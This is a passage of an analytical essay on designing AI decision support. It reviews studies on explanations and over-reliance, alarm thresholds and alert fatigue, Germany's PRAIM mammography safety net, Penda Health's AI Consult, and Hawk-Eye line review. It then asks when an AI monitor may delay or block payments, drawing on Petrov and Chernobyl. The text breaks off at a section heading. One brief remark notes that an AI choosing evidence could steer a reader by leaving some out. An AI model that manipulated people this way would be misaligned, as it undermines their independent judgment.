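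Explanations work better when they make advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze.

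The same route written out as "left, up, right" worked worse than the drawing and no better than a suggestion alone. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the reward for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that deferring to a machine is partly a choice about effort, so a designer can influence it by making checking easier or harder.

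Mazes make this approach look better than it is, because a wrong route always contains a visible error. A language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict, with nothing on the page to show the mistake. In the payment office, checking the explanation "this request fits the supplier's usual pattern" would take as long as checking the request itself. If the system instead showed the account numbers from the request and the last invoice side by side, comparing them would take a few seconds. It may be worth showing only explanations that are quicker to check than the request itself.

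### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has a problem like the officer's on a larger scale, because it needs people to check whether its AI models' statements are true. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues then measured which kinds of help lead raters to defer.

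Researchers built an AI that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI was 89.3% accurate, better than either alone.

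Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance on these difficult sentences, with about 72 raters in each group. The table compares seven of the nine against no assistance.

| What the raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
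| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at 86%, but they were also among those it misled most. Showing only the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help. Only the quotations-only format significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing only the verdict did no clear harm either, but raters who saw it did somewhat worse when it was wrong, and a larger sample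 might have shown a real effect.

Raters who saw the AI's confidence scores still accepted its wrong verdicts, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and did not exceed 62% for any of these sentences. A company might do better to use such scores to decide which cases need a person's full attention than to show them beside the verdict.

Quotations probably helped because a search can turn up useful material even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study saw citations attached to an answer, and the citations often seem to have misled them. A source that might inform people if they saw it on its own may instead persuade them when it comes with a verdict.

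Holmberg and colleagues describe a related design called "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each possibility and recommends none of them. Jain and colleagues tested something slightly different, because their quotations were not sorted into evidence for and against. In both designs the AI chooses the evidence, so it can steer a reader by leaving some out, as the purchasing manager did in his summary of three bids.

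The benefit of evidence also seems to depend on how skilled the person already is. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than no help. Practice may also explain part of the main result, in which people with quotations raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The comparison group had worked earlier, with less practice, and practised raters without help later brought the system to 90.3%. An experienced finance officer may therefore gain less from AI assistance than a new recruit, and a display that helped her in her first month could make her less accurate by her second year.

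### An AI that challenges the person

An adviser can also question how the person is approaching the decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) contains draft text for the documents that AI companies write to guide their models. Under this draft, the AI should point out options the user has missed, name biases that anyone in the user's position might have, and ask whether someone should make such a decision quickly or alone. It should also disagree openly, explain why, and then move on, since an adviser that merely agrees is little help.

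One of its examples concerns the head of an AI company whose safety team wants a pause, but whose rivals are rumoured to be close behind. The model answer suggests a middle option, a 90-day pause with set conditions for resuming. It describes the belief "our safety culture is better than theirs" as self-serving and hard to verify, and includes the question of what evidence would make the executive stop. According to Forethought, the leading chatbots mostly skipped such questions and went straight into detailed strategic analysis.

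This kind of challenge suits the payment office because an impostor depends on the officer accepting his framing. He presents her with only two options, paying by five o'clock or ruining an acquisition. An AI can show her a third option by asking what would happen if she delayed the payment until Monday.

Forethought's draft also tells the AI to hold back if the user would find a challenge frustrating or preachy, but to hold back less when the stakes are high. Without a limit like this, people would soon ignore the questions. But an officer is most likely to find them frustrating when she is in a hurry, and the impostor may be the one rushing her. For payments, the company could decide in advance which requests trigger a question, so the AI doesn't have to guess her mood. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft, calls its conclusions very tentative, and did not test it on users.

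A devil's advocate argues against whichever answer the person or the machine favours. Jain and colleagues' experiment came close to this by giving raters two opposing cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, each with quotations and reasoning. The two cases prevented the over-reliance that a single case caused but gave no benefit when the AI was right, possibly because the raters ignored them. Two persuasive arguments may also fail to help a person who cannot tell which is better.

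Bansal and colleagues tried a milder version that highlighted the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. In a pilot study, people who saw this version were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw a one-sided explanation, but they also benefited less from right advice. The final study kept this version and added another that showed the evidence for the second choice only when the AI was unsure. People who saw the added version agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but neither version made people significantly more accurate overall than a verdict with a confidence score did.

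Asking people questions about an AI's plan has had confusing results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of the group given no questions.

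Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but that seems premature because the two analyses give opposite results. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that saw them accepted the most flawed drafts. A company that chooses between such prompts by asking staff which they prefer could easily pick the worse one.

### Exchanging one error for another

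Many of these remedies make people less willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* shows this most clearly, because it measured both how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. It tested three changes to how GPT-4o's advice was worded or displayed. The first added a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information, the second highlighted the words the model was least certain of, and the third gave the reasoning for an answer without stating the answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the model's.

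| Form of advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers both significantly reduced over-reliance. Both also appear to have increased under-reliance, though that could be due to chance. The tradeoff was clear on a second task, estimating quantities. When the advice left out the last step of the calculation, the share of bad advice that had any influence fell from 85% to 57%, but the share of good advice that people ignored rose from 9% to 33%.

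A shift of that size on the 220 requests where the officer and the AI disagreed would help her avoid about 17 of the AI's mistakes but make her reject about 38 more of its right answers. *AI Watchdog* cites another experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but less than complete solutions did. That fits the maze results, since a complete solution is usually easier to check.

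Only the disclaimer helped on both counts, and only on the logic questions. This was the only significant improvement in the balance between the two errors among 12 comparisons, so it may well be luck. Even if the effect is real, people who see the same disclaimer every day will probably stop reading it.

Delays, hidden answers and highlighted doubts thus seem to reduce over-reliance largely by increasing under-reliance. Quotations without a verdict and routes drawn on a maze did better because they gave people a way to tell right advice from wrong. Delays, hidden answers and highlighted doubts can still be worth using where wrong approvals are very damaging, but the company should expect people to reject more good advice as a result.

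### The payment officer's screen

For an important request, these results suggest the following order:

1. The original message appears first, beside a fixed set of facts from the company's records. These include the account number in the request and the one on the last invoice, the sender's address and the chief executive's real address, and the amount next to recent payments. The screen shows no verdict, score or warning colour.
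2. The officer records whether she thinks the request is genuine, her main reason and how sure she is.
3. The AI's verdict appears, with the one record that supports it most and anything relevant that it found outside the fixed facts.
4. If the two verdicts differ, the screen gives her the chief executive's or supplier's number from the company's own directory and asks her to call.

The company decides in advance which facts to show her in the first step, so the AI cannot influence her first judgment by selecting them. In the fourth step she checks new evidence, because rereading the AI's argument would mostly expose her to the same persuasion again. The company should leave the AI's confidence off the screen unless its own tests show that displaying it helps.

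Requiring all four steps for every invoice would waste her time, and after a few hundred genuine requests she would probably type "genuine, 95%" without reading. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The company could require all four steps for new accounts and for amounts above a limit. For other requests, she would see the same facts and decide, and the AI's verdict would appear only if it differed from hers.

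The forged request for €84,000 meets both conditions. The officer would see the altered address and the unfamiliar account before any machine's advice, and the screen could also include a question about what would happen if the payment waited until Monday. Nobody has tested this exact sequence, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from online volunteers with little at stake. The case for showing easily checked facts first is stronger than the case for making her commit to a verdict, so a company that can make only one change should put the facts first.

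## Choosing when a monitor should raise an alarm

On routine payment requests, the officer's AI stays silent unless it disagrees with her. The company still has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the AI interrupts. A high threshold lets more frauds pass without a warning, while a low one produces so many false alarms that she may stop reading them.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

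The detection rate is the share of frauds that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine requests that trigger one. The base rate is the share of all requests that are fraudulent. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose the company receives 10,000 payment requests and 20 of them are fraudulent, so b is 0.002. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 18 of the frauds and about 200 of the 9,980 genuine requests, so only about 8 in 100 alarms are correct. The 2% is a share of the genuine requests, which outnumber the frauds 499 to 1. Someone who takes it as a share of the alarms may wrongly expect 98% of them to be correct.

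Catching more frauds would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even a detector that caught every fraud would still be wrong in about 91% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18%, close to the base rate of fraud.

The company can reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter, but it will then miss more frauds. The table compares two settings, using invented figures for how often the officer acts on an alarm.

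| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| True alarms | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | about 200 | about 20 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 8% | 41% |
| Share of alarms the officer heeds | 50% | 90% |
| Frauds stopped | 9 | 12.6 |

The strict setting flags fewer frauds but leads the officer to stop more, and she makes about 31 checks instead of 109. If she heeded more than 70% of the sensitive setting's alarms, that setting would stop more frauds than the strict one, but she would have to check over 150 requests. The table assumes that she heeds alarms at random. If she can dismiss many false ones at a glance, the sensitive setting becomes more attractive.

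An alarm threshold that worked in one workplace may not suit another. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British screening sites, the cases differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

### How people respond to frequent alarms

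Much of the evidence on frequent alarms comes from software that warns clinicians about drug interactions, allergies and doses. Clinicians can usually override a warning and prescribe the drug anyway. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant in hindsight. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

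Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to frequent warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit, including true ones. Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), cites a study of British hospital nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses probably receive more alerts on busy shifts, when they are also more hurried, so the alerts may not have caused all of the difference.

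People may override most alerts and still be thinking about each one. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, overriding most of them is correct. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient" as their reason. All three are sensible steps before changing a prescription, though some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

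*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) gives clearer evidence that clinicians use judgment when they override alerts. The alerts concerned common painkillers and appeared only for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% when the patient's record already listed such a drug, and only about 4% otherwise. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would do so again. A company that measures only the overall override rate would miss this pattern, and so miss the chance to stop sending alerts that clinicians have a reason to reject.

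One remedy is to give alarms different levels of urgency. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that used three levels. Its system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1.0% of reminders. The mandatory alerts covered the most serious problems and may have left doctors little choice, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the urgency level itself. But reminders made up 42% of all alerts and very rarely led to an interception.

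### A safety net for mammograms

The PRAIM study tested a monitor that raises an alarm only after the person has made a judgment. The study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests.

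The AI labelled examinations "normal" if they looked clearly harmless. If it rated an examination highly suspicious but a radiologist judged it unsuspicious, a "safety net" marked the worrying area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The developers set the threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would trigger the safety net.

At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women. The safety net triggered for 3,959 of their examinations, but it appeared on screen for only 2,233 because the radiologist using it had already found the rest suspicious. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of the 2,233 cases (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

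At least 9% of the alerts shown were therefore right about a cancer. The true share may be higher, because the study ended before anyone could learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right. The 9% figure is about as poor as that of the sensitive setting in the payment example, yet the radiologists still took the alerts seriously. One likely reason is that they saw only about one alert for every 117 women. Each alert also pointed to a place in the image that they could examine at once. The median reading time for these examinations was 99 seconds. A low share of genuine alarms seems tolerable when alarms are infrequent and quick to check and a miss is very serious.

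After statistical adjustment, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate was no higher (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). These figures cover the normal labels and the safety net together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

The comparison also depends heavily on the adjustment, without which the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and some read the "normal" ones with the AI, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for it. The clearest gain was in a very early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, some cases of which would never have become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.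 Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the AI.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Its first language-model assistant gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, AI Consult, checks the record automatically whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that the clinician can choose to open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can then disregard.

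*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda chose its alert thresholds. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because a diagnosis depends on them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

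Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool. For the other half, the AI ran invisibly and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, and physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 records. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

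The alerts did little on their own. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors that month was 4% and could have been due to chance. Penda then fixed slow responses, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

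The raters judged written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect better notes. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. About the same share of patients said they did not feel better with the tool (3.8%) as without it (4.3%).

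Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger test of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), which randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, which may explain why the raw and adjusted figures differ. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

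Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, so it may have resembled the earlier study's first month more than that study's later weeks.

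The alarms can also be wrong. Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from the earlier version found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a later review of 1,469 records by Agweyu and colleagues, identified actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. A company that pressures staff to clear every alert needs to be sure that its alerts are reliable.

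### Tennis umpires under electronic review

A monitor can change people's decisions before it raises any alarm. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studies this in men's professional tennis, where players could challenge an umpire's line call from 2006. After a challenge, the stadium screen shows where the ball landed according to Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. If the call was wrong, it is overturned in front of the crowd.

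Hawk-Eye recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare umpires' initial calls in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with it. They adjusted for where the ball landed, its speed, the score and the type of match.

Umpires called more close balls "in" when their calls were subject to review. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. Mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 millimetres inside it. Umpires had not become careless in general, since their initial error rate within 100 millimetres of the line on either side fell by 1.1 points, a change that could be due to chance. But their error rate on serves within 20 millimetres of the line rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%.

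Almog and colleagues think umpires were avoiding wrong "out" calls, which had become the more awkward mistake to correct. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, the reversal settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after the reversal the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument. The frequency of exposure alone would not explain the shift, because umpires moved towards wrong "in" calls even though challenges corrected 34% of those and only 22% of wrong "out" calls.

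Umpires' behaviour within matches fits this account. After a public reversal, they became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on close balls, and they reacted more strongly when the mistake was a wrong "out" call. But the study can't separate embarrassment from other explanations, such as learning from the corrections, and review was not randomly assigned. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments with data from both periods, the shift was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance.

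The finance officer could react in the same way. Suppose the AI checks every payment she approves but none that she refuses. She would get a warning and a conversation with her manager if she approved a forgery, but only a complaint from the supplier if she refused an invoice. She would have good reason to refuse whenever she was unsure. The company would see fewer frauds and credit the AI, without counting the genuine suppliers who were paid late. To find out whether her decisions have improved overall, it has to measure both kinds of mistake before and after it introduces the monitor, which means reviewing some of her refusals.

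Penda's clinicians may also have adapted to their monitor. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and did not fall among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Some of the drop could also have come from clinicians learning what to type to avoid a pop-up, especially once Penda began comparing them with their peers.

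### When silence looks like clearance

The absence of an alarm is evidence that a payment request is legitimate, but people can read too much into it. With the strict setting, 9,966 requests raise no alarm and 6 of them are fraudulent. The chance of fraud in a request without an alarm is therefore about 1 in 1,660, compared with 1 in 500 across all requests. Only the officer can still catch those six frauds, and the officer may make an omission error by approving them because no alarm was raised.

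Suppose she would catch half of the frauds without a monitor, or 10 of the 20. With the strict setting, she stops 12.6 by heeding alarms, and 3 more only if she reads the unflagged requests as carefully as before. With a weaker monitor that detected only half the frauds, she would stop 9 by heeding 90% of the alarms. If she also stopped reading the unflagged requests, the company would be worse off than with no monitor.

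The PRAIM figures are weak evidence of this effect. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when at least one of them used the AI software, and 0.23 when neither did. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose which software to use, so the difference may have another cause. But we would also expect such a difference if the label made some radiologists look less carefully, as the absence of a mark seems to have done in the British mammography study.

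When AI Consult has no alert to raise, it shows a green tick rather than nothing. Penda added the tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick confirms that the AI has finished, but clinicians could easily take it to mean that their decision is right. The table shows how often the physician raters found an error, by the AI's final colour.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
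|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A green rating was associated with fewer errors in three of the four parts, but a third of the treatments rated green still contained an error. For tests ordered, the colour did not predict errors. In one visit, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

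A monitor can also be silent because it has failed. Early in the Penda study, red alerts did not always appear on screen. During that period, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the AI had produced several red alerts, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

The payment monitor should therefore not show a green tick or the word "safe". It could instead list what it checked and what it did not, such as "Account number matches the last invoice. Sender's address matches the directory. Delivery of goods not checked." The officer then knows what she still has to check. A check that the AI could not complete should look different from one that found no problem. A separate alarm should go off if the monitor stops running, as Bainbridge recommended for industrial plants.

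She may stop reading such a list too once she has seen it a few hundred times. Korom and colleagues did not compare the green tick with a list of checks, so it is uncertain how much the wording would help. Including only the checks that matter for the payment would at least keep the list short.

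## Deciding whether the machine may delay or block a decision

The finance officer can ignore even a well-worded warning and pay the impostor. The company could let the AI delay or block payments. That would protect the company from some of her mistakes but expose it to more of the AI's.

### A ladder of powers

In the table below, each power interferes more with the officer's decision than the one above it.

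| Power | What happens to the forged request | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The AI records its suspicion, and the officer sees nothing | An auditor's time later |
| Warn | The officer sees the altered address but can still pay at once | A few seconds of attention |
| Require a reason | She can pay only after writing down why she thinks the request is genuine | A minute or two |
| Delay | The payment waits for a set time, such as until Monday morning | A late payment |
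| Call a second person | A colleague must also approve the payment | The colleague's time and a longer wait |
| Block | The AI refuses the payment, and nobody in the office can release it | A genuine supplier goes unpaid |

If the AI can delay a payment, the company has to decide what happens when the delay ends. If the money then goes out automatically, an impostor only has to wait, but if the request lapses unless somebody confirms it, a busy office may forget to confirm a genuine supplier's request. Letting requests lapse seems safer for large sums, as long as the company tells the supplier.

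A company can also start by having the AI only log suspicious payments. This won't stop any fraud, but the company can use the log to count how many genuine payments the AI would have held up if it had been allowed to.

### When an intervention pays

Let p be the share of alarms that are genuine, H the loss from a successful fraud and c the cost of interfering with a genuine payment. Intervening pays on average when

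p·H > (1 − p)·c

With the sensitive setting described earlier, about 8 in 100 alarms point to real fraud. Suppose a successful fraud costs €50,000. The expected loss from ignoring an alarm is 0.08 × 50,000, or €4,000. If delaying a genuine payment costs €200 in staff time and late fees, the expected cost of a delay is 0.92 × 200, or €184, so the company should delay. If refusing a genuine payment costs €5,000 in penalties and lost goodwill, the expected cost of a refusal is 0.92 × 5,000, or €4,600. That is more than the €4,000 it would save, so the company should not refuse.

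An intervention breaks even when p equals c/(H + c), which is 0.4% for the delay and 9.1% for the refusal. A detector far too unreliable to justify refusing payments can therefore still be reliable enough to justify delaying them.

The size of the possible loss also matters. For the forged request for €84,000, ignoring an alarm has an expected cost of €6,720, so refusing the payment is better than doing nothing. But the company can also delay the payment and telephone the supplier. If that stops 90% of frauds, refusing would stop only the remaining 10% in addition, saving about €670 per alarm on a payment of this size but adding €4,416 per alarm in wrongly refused payments. For a €50,000 fraud, refusing becomes better than delaying only when about half or more of the alarms are genuine.

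The company should calculate p only from payments the officer would otherwise have made, because a gate adds nothing where she would have refused. If she would have caught half of the flagged frauds herself, p falls from 8% to about 4%. Delaying flagged payments is still worthwhile, but the case for blocking them is weaker.

Delay does little damage only when the danger is not urgent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019. The alarm system, which did not use AI, could not call the fire brigade because France wanted to avoid false callouts. Instead, it alerted an employee on his third day in the job, who sent a guard to check the attic. The climb took six minutes, and the guard was in the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. A needless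 callout costs very little compared with a cathedral, so under the cost rule the alarm system should have been allowed to call the fire brigade.

### Maggetti's argument from two disasters

In *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the political scientist Maggetti (2026) argues that a person should have the final say when a false alarm would do more damage than a missed danger, and that the machine should have it when the reverse is true. He supports this with two counterfactuals, in which he changes one feature of a historical event and asks what would have followed.

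The first begins on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch". According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later recalled that the system reported the "highest" confidence. Petrov thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles, knew that the system was new, and had no confirmation from radar. He correctly treated the report as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol, according to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025).

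Maggetti imagines replacing Petrov with an AI that has authority to retaliate whenever its confidence passes a threshold. The AI also takes account of the political situation, in which an American attack looks more likely because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. The AI begins a launch sequence before ground radar can show that no missiles are coming.

In Maggetti's second counterfactual, the Chernobyl nuclear plant has an AI that can only advise. On the night of the accident in April 1986, the operators had withdrawn most of the reactor's control rods and disabled two automatic shutdown circuits to finish a test. The AI detects the danger, recommends an immediate shutdown and sounds an alarm. The supervising engineer orders the operators to silence it. The reactor explodes as it did in reality, and investigators later recover a log of the AI's accurate warnings.

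Maggetti proposes different safeguards depending on whether people or the machine have the final say. Where people have it, no single sensor should be able to trigger an attack warning, the machine should display its uncertainty, and the law should guarantee people a minimum time to think. Where the machine has it, the machine should enforce hard limits that operators cannot change. Disabling the machine should require two independent officials and trigger an immediate notice to the regulator.

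The counterfactuals illustrate the rule more than they support it, because Maggetti chose how well each machine works. One launches missiles on false data and the other never makes a mistake. To check that his stories were plausible, he asked three chatbots a one-sentence question about each, and their answers largely agreed with him. Their agreement adds little support, since they had probably learned from the same accounts of these events.

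Petrov's success also did not depend on a specifically human ability, since a machine could check whether radar confirms an attack, whether launching only five missiles makes military sense, and how long a sensor has been in service. His case supports requiring independent evidence at least as strongly as it supports relying on intuition. It also shows why a company should base the AI's powers on how often its alarms have been right, not on the confidence it reports.

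The Chernobyl reactor had automatic systems that could shut it down, but the operators switched them off. An AI with the same power would also have needed protection from the operators, so the rule that two people must agree to disable it may matter more than the power itself. Shutting down was also risky, because the control rods had graphite tips that could briefly strengthen the reaction as the rods went in. A late order to shut down could therefore have made things worse, which shows that a machine with the final say needs a safe action to take.

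### When both errors are catastrophic

Maggetti compares how harmful the two errors are, but the rule for intervening also includes how often the machine is right. If both errors are equally harmful, intervening is worthwhile only when more than half of the alarms are genuine. The decision then depends entirely on the machine's reliability, which is hard to measure for very rare events.

Nuclear warning may come close to this situation. Maggetti classes a false alarm as the worse error here, but a government that ignores a real attack may lose the missiles it would need to respond. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the balance depends on a country's forces. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a government may feel it must launch them on warning. Submarines are generally much harder to destroy, so a country that relies on them can wait. A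 country that gave up its silos would have much less to lose by doubting an alarm, however good or bad its AI was.

Lin also describes a false alarm that might have passed a check across several sensors. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in an attack, so Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the data as a real attack. Recognising the error required information from outside the warning system. For the same reason, the finance officer telephones a number from the company directory instead of asking the AI to reread the message.

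If the company does not know what share of its AI's alarms are genuine, it can test each power against a range of plausible shares. Suppose the range is 2% to 30%. Delaying a payment is worthwhile at both ends, since the expected loss from ignoring an alarm is at least €1,000 and a delay costs at most €196. Refusing a payment is worthwhile at 30% but loses €3,900 per alarm at 2%. The company can therefore allow delays immediately and wait for better evidence before it allows refusals.

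Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear forces lead to similar advice. He considers a use less risky if people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known truth, if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if a separate mechanism can limit the damage when the AI fails. A payment hold can meet all of these conditions, while a machine that interprets a possible nuclear attack within minutes meets few of them.

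Maggetti calls his rule a heuristic and accepts that regulators must deal with both kinds of error at once. The rule seems most useful as a starting point when one error is clearly worse than the other and the machine can take a safe action.

### Three aircraft systems

Aviation has given machines different degrees of authority, with very different results.

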